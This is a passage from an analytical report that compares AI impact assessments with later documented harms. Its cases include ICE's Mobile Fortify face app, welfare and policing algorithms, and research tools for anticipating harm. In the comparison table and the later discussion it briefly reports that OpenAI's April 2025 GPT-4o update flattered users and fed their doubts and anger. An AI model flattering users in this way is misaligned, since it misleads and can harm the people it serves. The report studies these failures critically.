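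A fair check uses the version that was public when the harm occurred. ICE warned of bias in Hurricane Score in its 2024 inventory but withdrew the warning in the 2025 version. Someone who read only the 2025 version would conclude that ICE had never warned of bias, while a reader of the 2024 version alone would credit ICE with the warning without knowing it was later withdrawn. The inventories do not link entries to their earlier versions, so readers have to find and compare them.

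### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to photograph people's faces. The app can also capture fingerprints without contact and photograph identity documents. It sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems search government records and return possible matches with personal details. According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's inventory entry for the app, CBP owns the matching software, which the technology company NEC supplies. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the software.

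*Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, by the news site 404 Media, cites user manuals that describe a bank of 200 million images. It reports that an agent could see a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge had ordered their deportation. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group, says the app can also show information about family members.

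Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the government databases the technology draws on. The two totals may not count the same collections. Both are far larger than the British police database, and a larger database raises the risk of lookalikes.

Matching faces is also harder in the street. According to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App*, the app uses a system that normally checks people as they enter or leave the country. A traveller at an airport stands still in front of a fixed camera, whereas an agent in the street may photograph someone from an angle, in poor light or as they turn away.

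DHS justifies the app by saying that agents in the field often have little information about a person and have to search several separate systems to confirm who they are. It says the app makes this faster and more efficient, and that it supports immigration enforcement, authorised investigations and the protection of victims. This benefit is plausible, and a correct match could also end a mistaken stop sooner. But faster identification is an improvement only if it is usually right, and ICE's entry gives no error rate and no comparison with the older method.

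### The missing privacy impact assessment

A privacy threshold analysis is a short internal document that officials use to decide whether a project needs a full privacy impact assessment. The department completed one for Mobile Fortify in February 2025, about three months before agents began to use the app. According to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, the department acknowledged in the analysis that the app would collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

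The department's own policy seems to have required a full privacy impact assessment. According to Biometric Update, such an assessment is required under the policy for any mobile app that collects sensitive data such as fingerprints or precise location, as is notice when the data are collected. The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), sent by the American privacy group EPIC and other organisations, states that the threshold analysis itself recorded that an assessment was required. ICE still had not written one specifically for the app.

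An older assessment of a related database might cover some of the same risks, such as how long the government keeps a photograph. But it would be a poor substitute for an assessment of the app, because the app changes who takes the picture, where they take it, and what happens to the person right afterward. If an airport camera fails to match a traveller, an officer can look at the passport. If the app returns the wrong name for someone in the street, the agent may have no document to check it against and may be about to make an arrest.

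The threshold analysis recorded that agents would scan people without asking them, but it described this as a feature of the plan, so it does not count as a warning of the harms that followed. A full assessment would have had to discuss how this could harm people and how to reduce that harm. The public did not know that the app existed until June 2025, when 404 Media reported on leaked emails.

### The inventory entry of January 2026

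In its January 2026 inventory, DHS listed Mobile Fortify as deployed and high-impact, and dated its first operational use to 20 May 2025. ICE answered that pre-deployment testing, the AI impact assessment and an independent review were all "in progress". It had also not finished its plans for monitoring, a fail-safe or appeals. DHS wrote that the app's potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". ICE gave the same answer for its tool to screen job applicants' CVs.

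The rules come from the April 2025 memorandum by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency should complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, and ICE deployed Mobile Fortify the month after the memorandum appeared. However, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that agencies had until April 2026 to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the minimum requirements. ICE could therefore argue in January that it still had time. That argument is hard to reconcile with the purpose of pre-deployment testing, because tests completed later cannot protect people during the first eight months of use.

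ICE could also have tried to avoid these questions by declaring that the app was not high-impact. The department made that declaration for 46 other active uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact, many of them at ICE and CBP. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps officers find information for enforcement. The department argued that ELITE's output is limited to address data and is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. By classing Mobile Fortify as high-impact, the department acknowledged that the app could be such a basis, and it had to disclose publicly that the safeguards were unfinished.

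The inventory was useful because it let anyone read that the assessment of Mobile Fortify was incomplete, which was not possible with Grok. The entry gave critics a precise date and a list of missing safeguards, but it came too late to warn the people whom agents had already scanned.

### The July 2026 update

The department published a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline of 3 April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had more than 50 high-impact systems and had generally filled in the missing answers about their risks.

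Some systems instead moved to categories with fewer obligations. Since September 2025, ICE had used a tool that reads licence plates, but it now listed the tool as a pilot and deleted its answers about safeguards. OMB exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum requirements. CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the risk information it had published. ICE retired Hurricane Score and the CV-screening tool.

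FedScoop's account of the update does not mention Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE finished the app's assessment. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that agents were still using the app in June 2026. By then, ICE should have met the minimum requirements, obtained a waiver or stopped using the app.

A later assessment could still lead to a stricter threshold for matches, better training or a way for people to correct a false record, but it could not have predicted mistakes that agents had already made. The January entry shows that the app had no completed AI impact assessment for at least eight months.

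### Misidentifications and scans of citizens

The best-documented error involves a woman whom agents detained during an immigration raid in Oregon. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that, according to a CBP official's testimony, agents used Mobile Fortify on her and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1353*.

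If the app returns two different names for the same face, the agent should realize that something is wrong, because at most one can be correct. A single wrong name is more dangerous because the screen may show nothing that contradicts it. The agent may then act on another person's nationality or deportation order.

A wrong match does more damage when agents treat it as conclusive than when they treat it as a lead. In the inventory, the department describes the app's results as "possible matches". But according to 404 Media, ICE has called them a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. Agents need further evidence to confirm a possible match, but they have no reason to look for it if they consider the match definitive.

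Wikipedia's article *Mobile Fortify* mentions a US citizen whom agents wrongly believed to be in the country illegally. It also reports a claim by Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, that agents could ignore a person's birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. If that is ICE's practice, a citizen would struggle to correct an error on the spot, and in January 2026 ICE had not finished setting up an appeal process for correcting it later.

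Cox reports that ICE has also used the app on Americans in other circumstances, and Bloomberg reports that agents have used it while detaining protesters. These scans can be harmful even if the match is correct, because the person may not have agreed to be identified and the government may keep the picture. Being scanned may also discourage a protester from protesting again. In January 2026 Illinois sued over the department's immigration operations in the state, and Just Futures Law cites the complaint in its guide to the app. A court has yet to test the complaint's allegations.

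None of this shows how often the app is wrong. One well-documented case could be a rare failure or one of many that nobody reported. ICE could measure the error rate by comparing a random sample of matches with fingerprints or verified documents. The test should also include people for whom the app found no match, since a missed match can lead an agent to doubt a truthful answer.

### What "not assessed" means for prediction

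The harms from Mobile Fortify count as "not assessed". The department had completed neither a privacy impact assessment nor an AI impact assessment for the app, so it had published no forecast to compare with what happened. As with ArriveCAN, the label applies regardless of what officials may have known privately.

Leaving such cases out of the score would reward agencies for not assessing their most dangerous systems. Suppose an agency runs ten systems and assesses only the six least controversial. Those six cause five harms, four of which were listed in their assessments. The other four systems cause another five harms. Recall is 80% if we count only the assessed systems, but 40% if we count all ten systems. The 80% measures how good the assessments are, while the 40% measures how much warning the public received. The same problem arises if an agency reclassifies a risky system so that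 it no longer needs an assessment.

Biometric Update's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets* reports that the department's inspector general, who works independently of ICE, warned in a February 2025 audit that relying on facial recognition risked misidentifying people. The audit dates from the same month as the privacy threshold analysis, three months before the app launched.

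In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The coalition that included EPIC sent its letter in November. These warnings show that the danger was foreseeable, but not that ICE's assessment foresaw it. The Oregon case supports the critics' warning that the app would mistake one person for another. It does not show whether they were right about how common or serious such errors would be.

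ICE now plans to give a second face recognition app to potentially more than 1,000 local police agencies. Cox obtained an internal department document about the plan. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and said that it did not acknowledge the harms. He predicts that the app will produce false matches, draw local police into immigration decisions they have no training to make, and make communities less safe. If ICE publishes the number of scans, the results of later identity checks and the arrests that follow, outsiders will be able to test at least the prediction about false matches.

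## What the assessments missed in common, and why

The table compares twelve systems by the main harm on record, the warning people could have read beforehand, and the outcome. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o has its own row because the company had published a system card for the original model but nothing for the update.

| System | Main documented harm | What the document said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
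| ArriveCAN | Wrongful quarantine orders to about 10,200 travellers | Covered the certificate reader and relied on an officer to correct mistakes | Not assessed |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Scores that reproduced a large racial gap | Warned that biased records could distort the scores | Foreseen in the scores; unrealised in decisions |
| South Wales Police live cameras | Unlawful intrusion on privacy | Discussed privacy, but not officers' freedom to choose whom and where to scan | Partly foreseen |
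| Police National Database search | More false matches for women and for Black and Asian people | No published warning | Missed |
| Smart Check | Biased selection for welfare investigations | Planned to watch for bias, but did not expect it to reverse | Averted for people with a migration background; partly foreseen for women and Dutch nationals |
| UK advances model | More needless checks on older people and non-UK nationals | Warned of biased data, but named no group | Partly foreseen |
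| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Disinformation and fraud | Listed both, but not who would suffer or what would make them succeed | Partly foreseen |
| GPT-4o | Emotional attachment to the chatbot | Named emotional reliance and proposed further study | Foreseen |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery that fed users' doubts and anger | Nothing published | Not assessed |
| Stable Diffusion | Sexual deepfakes and new child abuse images | Forbade impersonation and showing sexual images to unwilling viewers | Partly foreseen |
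| Grok image editing | An estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | X's risk reports did not mention Grok | Not assessed |
| Mobile Fortify | Wrong identification of a detained woman | Promised to identify the impacts later | Not assessed |

The assessments plainly missed only one harm, the bias in the Police National Database search. More often, a document mentioned the danger too vaguely, or the organisation released something that no assessment had covered.

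### Seven possible gaps

Seven gaps might explain these results. A case counts for a gap if the record shows that gap, and against it if the record shows the opposite. The last column covers cases where the record is unclear or the question does not arise, for example because nobody published an assessment.

| Possible gap | Cases for | Cases against | Unclear or not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment covered the model but not the service around it | 3: ArriveCAN, South Wales, Stable Diffusion | 5: Allegheny, Smart Check, UK advances, GPT-2 and GPT-3, GPT-4o | 4 |
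| The organisation relied on human review without testing it | 5: ArriveCAN, Allegheny, South Wales, Police National Database, UK advances | 0 | 7 |
| Nobody reassessed the system after a change | 3: ArriveCAN, GPT-4o update, Grok | 4: Allegheny, Smart Check, UK advances, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 5 |
| The developer treated harm as misuse by others | 4: GPT-2 and GPT-3, GPT-4o update, Stable Diffusion, Grok | 1: GPT-4o | 7 |
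| The assessment left out harm that builds up over time | 1: GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 2: Allegheny, GPT-4o | 9 |
| The authors named bias but did not fully measure it in live use | 3: UK advances, GPT-2 and GPT-3, Stable Diffusion | 4: Allegheny, Smart Check, South Wales, Police National Database | 5 |
| The organisation neglected appeals and corrections | 3: ArriveCAN, Allegheny, Mobile Fortify | 0 | 9 |

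The most consistent gap concerns human review. In five government systems, officials relied on employees to catch the software's mistakes without first testing whether they would. ArriveCAN sent its orders even when the officer had decided correctly, and police inspectors found that some investigators trusted facial matches too much. But in Allegheny County, screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, so human review there did work to some extent.

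The evidence on appeals suggests that people had no easy way to challenge an algorithm's results, but it comes from only three cases. Families in Allegheny County cannot see their scores. Canada's border agency at first refused to correct its false quarantine entries, and ICE had not finished its plans for appeals eight months after agents began using Mobile Fortify.

Three of the four systems labelled "not assessed" had changed since an earlier assessment or gained a new feature. This is partly because the label applies only where an organisation skipped an assessment it should have made. But the Canadian government, OpenAI and X had all published risk documents before, so they knew how to write one. Mobile Fortify is similar, since ICE put software that normally checks travellers at the border into a phone app for use in the street. Amsterdam and the DWP did re-examine their systems. Amsterdam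 found that the bias had changed direction, and the DWP found that its model worked poorly for people over 44.

The common complaint that assessors study the model and ignore the service around it holds in only three of the eight cases that can test it. X did the opposite in its annual reports, which covered the social network but left out the AI model it had added.

Only AI companies attributed the harm mainly to misuse by others. OpenAI was largely right to do so with GPT-2 and GPT-3, since propagandists and scammers did use its models. Focusing on misuse was less helpful with the April 2025 update, where the problem was that the model itself flattered users.

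The evidence on bias is mixed. The DWP has not tested for bias by race or sex, but Allegheny County and Amsterdam both checked for bias while their systems were in use. South Wales Police denied that its software could be biased, and national police chiefs knew of test results that they did not publish.

Only three systems offer evidence about harm that builds up over time, and OpenAI described that danger clearly in the GPT-4o system card. The number may be small because slow harms seldom reach the news.

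These counts don't establish a cause. Untested human review may be just as common in systems that have harmed nobody, and twelve cases are too few to tell seven possible causes apart.

### Forms, motivation and time

People who fill in a form tend to think about the questions on it. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, found signs of this among 38 students on a university course about AI and ethics. Teams of three or four played the staff of a company planning a realistic video chatbot. Each team filled in one of three real templates, from the Canadian government, the US CIO Council (a body of federal technology officials) or Microsoft. Each student listed the three issues they thought mattered most, both before and after filling in the template.

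After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their lists, and nobody else did. Several who had used the CIO Council's template began to worry about children. In both cases, the template had a question on that subject. Some students also raised wider effects, such as job losses, that no one had listed before. The exercise took one 80-minute class and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the results are only suggestive.

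A form with a question about disability might have helped Dare and Gambrill, who did not mention the subject in their review of the Allegheny tool. But such questions do not guarantee careful answers. South Wales Police completed an equality assessment, which is meant to raise the subject of discrimination, without checking the software.

Assessments also depend on the motivation of the people who complete them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to adopt responsible AI ("RAI") practices. Its governance team had written templates and training modules, but most data scientists saw little connection between these and their own work. One skipped the section on fairness. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to,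 and one team completed them afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The researchers observed only one organisation and could not record the meetings, but their account could explain why so many model cards contain only the blank template.

Staff who take impact assessments seriously still face practical limits. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) examined 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and drew on interviews with eight employees. The company trained its teams and gave each a representative who reviewed the answers. Teams identified some specific harms. For example, one system made automatic compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released enough tracks, so newer musicians could lose listeners.

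The teams could not always see how their system combined with others to produce what a listener heard. Reorganisations had left some of them with old software they did not fully understand. Many teams had no suitable measure of harm, no baseline to compare it with and no threshold for taking action. Long-term effects were especially hard to measure, and teams often lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the company recommended.

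Some of the public cases show the same difficulties. In Canada, one agency assessed software that another had built, and OpenAI had no score for emotional reliance when it released GPT-4o. But Ashar and colleagues did not compare the assessments with later harms, so their study explains why assessors struggle but not which harms they overlook as a result.

### Measures that stand in for harm

What assessors measure may not be the harm itself. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which people experience, from "impacts", which organisations can measure and act on. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much pollution a project would add to a river, but that figure does not measure illness among people who drink the water. The paper warns that organisations may choose measures of algorithmic impact that are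 convenient but too distant from what people suffer.

The DWP's figures fit this explanation well. Every refusal counts in the model's favour, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate. OpenAI's newer tests similarly score the chatbot's replies, not the user's health months later. The explanation is less useful for ArriveCAN, where officials left out the exemption calculation altogether rather than choosing a poor measure of it.

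Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment makes nobody accountable unless it goes to a body that can order changes. An agency that writes a privacy impact assessment usually judges its own work. The case of the Police National Database supports this argument, because police chiefs reversed their own remedy for its bias long before the data protection regulator heard about the test results. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check without an order from a regulator, but the official who made that decision had to answer to the city council.

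In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025) doubts that statistics about a model reveal much about what happens to people. For example, American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Even if the error rates had been equal, courts would have to justify detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed. Hans de Zwart objected to Smart Check on similar grounds.

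Hiring software raises a similar problem. Its makers advertise that their products pass bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no company that has let outsiders test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. One program that analyses video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf. A program can treat every group equally and still base its scores on details that are irrelevant to the job.

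Narayanan traces many harms to a lack of explanations and appeals, which protect people once a system is in use. Impact assessments and bias audits mostly concern the system's design. The three cases of neglected appeals support this view.

But statistics can describe a real danger. A Black woman whose photograph is in the police database has good reason to care about the false match rate, because a false match could make her a suspect. Bias figures also gave Amsterdam a reason to change its model and later abandon it. Narayanan accepts that companies and governments have usually been willing to fix plainly discriminatory algorithms after public pressure, and cites Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV-screening program.

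### Systems that could not do the job

Some harms may have occurred simply because the software was not good enough for the task. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance a task requires with the performance developers can realistically achieve. Voicemail transcription is useful even with mistakes, because the recipient can usually guess the meaning, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a court transcript.

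The researchers examined 774 cases, 261 of which involved harm, and turned the risk factors they found into seven charts for judging an idea before anyone builds it. They tried the charts on six further examples. Because they already knew how the harmful cases had ended, their work does not show that a team could have used the charts to predict those harms.

Smart Check fits the theory, since its flags in the pilot were hardly more reliable than the caseworkers'. Mobile Fortify may fit as well, because an arrest requires a very reliable match and photographs taken in the street are often poor. However, ICE has not published an error rate. Grok does not fit, since it harmed people by doing what its users asked. Saxena and colleagues deliberately excluded such misuse.

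### Discretion and incentives

An organisation may also know about a harm and prefer not to record it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) considers a law requiring private companies to assess their algorithms. Regulators would have to rely on the companies for information and expertise, and the companies could interpret the duty in ways that protect their profits and limit their legal liability. Selbst therefore expects that such a law would at first do little to make companies consider harm early.

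Stable Diffusion's model card is consistent with this. Its developers listed the most serious harms as things users must not do, which also supported the terms of their licence. X may have left Grok out for a similar reason, but nobody outside the company knows.

Fear of liability can discourage or encourage warnings, depending on whether the law punishes a company more for admitting a risk or for leaving it out. American companies can be punished for hiding a material risk from investors, and OpenAI's warning about emotional reliance could help either side in court.

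Selbst limits the argument to private companies, but government agencies also use their discretion this way. The US Department of Homeland Security moved several systems into categories with fewer requirements to disclose risks. The department had no profits to protect, so being free to classify its own systems may matter more than the profit motive.

### What a count of correct warnings leaves out

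Selbst sees documentation as a second purpose of assessments, besides foresight, because a record of what developers decided, and why, can help regulators write better rules later, even if companies do not comply fully. Even a poor assessment can be useful in court. In the Bridges case, South Wales Police had put its reasoning about bias in writing, which gave Edward Bridges's lawyers a specific claim to challenge.

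Assessments can also change a system in ways that have little to do with predicting a particular harm. Ashar and colleagues report that the process led teams at the streaming company to use less data, add safety mechanisms and start projects that improved recommendations and search. They did not measure whether listeners or musicians were harmed less afterwards, and they helped run the process they evaluated, so outside evidence would be more convincing.

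A camera pilot in San José, California, is a clearer example of a changed design. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, drove it through one district occasionally, and gave the pictures to companies training software to recognise objects. These included potholes, dumped rubbish and obstructed bicycle lanes, but also tents and vehicles people were living in.

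The city's privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with Data & Society, the New York research institute where Metcalf also worked. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), by researchers at the institute, describes what followed. Residents feared the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know what it was for, and some questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters.

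In 2024, before the assessment was finished, the Guardian published a front-page article about the pilot. The public reacted strongly, and the city dropped the detection of encampments and lived-in vehicles. It turned instead to road safety, which residents had called a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese credit the newspaper more than their own assessment for making the city act. Their account is credible because it goes against their interest in claiming the success for themselves. The assessment still contributed by giving the city an alternative that residents wanted. The case fits "averted" reasonably well because residents named the harm and the people at risk, and the city changed its plans before adopting the technology more widely. But nobody can tell whether the city would have made the same change without the article.

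City staff told the researchers that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. Young and Kneese recommend reporting directly to senior officials, holding open hearings and publishing early findings, while keeping private sessions for the people most at risk. They also suggest working with journalists, but acknowledge that this could make an organisation less willing to let assessors in.

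### Tools for anticipating harm

Researchers have built several tools to help developers think of more harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a table of people a system might affect and mistakes it might make. For each combination, the tool generates an unfinished scenario, such as one about a qualified applicant rejected by hiring software. A language model and paid online workers then complete the scenario with a possible harm.

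*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works while someone is writing instructions for a language model. It displays news about related incidents and suggests possible uses, harms and people who could be affected. The tool in *RiskRAG* drafts the risk section of a model card from the cards of similar models and from recorded incidents. The one in *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product with past incidents that may hold lessons for it.

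Nahar and colleagues instead built software that generates short, surprising stories about harm a developer's own product could cause. In one story, repair-scheduling software postpones maintenance on a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until a disabled employee is trapped inside.

| Tool | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *AHA!* | 9 specialists in responsible AI | All saw plausible harms they thought they would have overlooked |
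| *Farsight* | 42 people who build AI applications | Users later named 2.4 more harms without help, or 3.0 more after using a simpler version |
| *RiskRAG* | 50 developers, then 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media workers | 74% of the first group preferred its reports; developers in the second study named more risks and remedies |
| *RiskLens* | 21 people familiar with AI | They rated their risk plans higher on all 11 measures afterwards |
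| Invented stories, by Nahar and colleagues | 29 practitioners | They spent about ten times as long identifying harms and named more kinds than people who read ordinary stories |

These trials show that the tools can produce longer and more varied lists. The researchers never waited to see which harms occurred, so there is no direct evidence that the tools improve prediction.

The Farsight trial came closest to testing the quality of participants' warnings. Participants listed possible harms from an email summariser, practised with one of three aids on another task, and then listed harms from an article summariser without help. Those who had used either version of Farsight named more harms the second time, while those who had used a conventional written guide did not. Seven raters who did not know which aid each participant had used judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and the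 average ratings did not change significantly.

More warnings of the same quality could still be an improvement. If 40% of a team's warnings come true, a list of five will include two real harms and a list of eight about three. But the evidence that quality stayed the same comes from raters who rarely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, so they could easily have missed an improvement or a decline. Participants also wrote the second list in the same session as the training, so the trial does not show whether the benefit lasts.

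In the AHA! experiments, the researchers collected 4,113 examples of harm and judged only 7% of them meaningless, but an example only had to be sensible and relevant to count as meaningful, not likely. Asking about repeated mistakes produced examples of much the same kinds of harm as asking about a single mistake. The tool might therefore do little to reveal harm that builds up over time, though the researchers thought the wording of the questions might have been too subtle. Some of the specialists also worried that developers would have to sort through a huge list of harms, or would copy it without thinking.

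A test of RiskRAG compared its suggestions with the risks listed in 215 popular model cards. When the tool drew on five similar cards, it found 71% of the listed risks, and 32% of its suggestions matched one. With 15 cards it found 78%, but only 15% of its suggestions matched. Some of the unmatched suggestions were probably sound, because even popular cards are incomplete. The larger problem is that a tool can score well on this test by repeating what developers already write, and they write little about deliberate misuse. Using incident reports should help correct this, but the test could not show whether it did.

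After reading about the risks, developers and media workers became less confident in their choice between two AI models. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG than with ordinary model cards, but the difference was not statistically significant. RiskRAG may have improved their judgement, but only if they had been too confident before.

Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens on products that appeared after those used to build it. For 128 of 150 products (85%), OpenAI's GPT-4o model rated the past incident chosen by RiskLens as more relevant than the one found by a simple text search. But GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train RiskLens, and the test did not check whether the new products later caused similar harm. The separate study with people had no control group, so participants might have rated their plans higher because they had spent more time on them.

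A stronger trial would give a tool to a randomly chosen half of a large group of development teams. Before launch, every team would record its warnings and a probability for each. A year later, investigators who did not know which teams had used the tool would look for harm in all the products, including harm that nobody had listed. To count averted harms fairly, the investigators would also need a record of the changes each team had made in response to its warnings.
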